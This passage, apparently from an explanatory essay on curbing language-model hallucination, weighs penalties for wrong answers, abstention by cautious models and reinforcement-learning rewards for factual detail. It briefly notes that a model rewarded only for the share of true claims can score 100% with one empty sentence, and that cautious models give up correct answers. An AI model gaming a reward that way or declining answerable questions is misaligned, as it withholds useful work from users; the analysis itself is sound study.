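A penalty of one point avoids 18 wrong answers and loses only two right ones. Raising it to three points avoids another 12 wrong answers but loses 18 right ones. The one-point penalty is clearly worthwhile for almost any use. The three-point penalty makes sense for questions about drug doses but probably not for trivia.

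Real models can lose many right answers when they are more cautious. In the test by Bang and colleagues, the more cautious of two Llama models of the same size gave fewer wrong answers, but also about 10 percentage points fewer right ones. The two releases differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide to how many right answers are lost through abstention. Models also have plenty of room to be more cautious. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models answered 98.3% of the complete questions, yet got 57.4% of the questions from specialist fields wrong.

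A model can only answer a short question or decline it, but in a document the reward has to act on individual details. Kang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, and their model then gave a brief description of *Sam and Friends* instead of inventing a plot. Of the remedies here, this comes closest to reducing the demand for details itself, because the model stopped supplying those that plot summaries usually have, although a user who wanted the plot didn't get it.

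The reward also has to discourage empty answers, because a model scored only on the share of its claims that are true can get 100% with one safe sentence. Even a reward that balances accuracy and detail may work better in some genres than in others. Press releases, unlike biographies, have no usual phrase for a missing detail, so developers would have to teach the model one.
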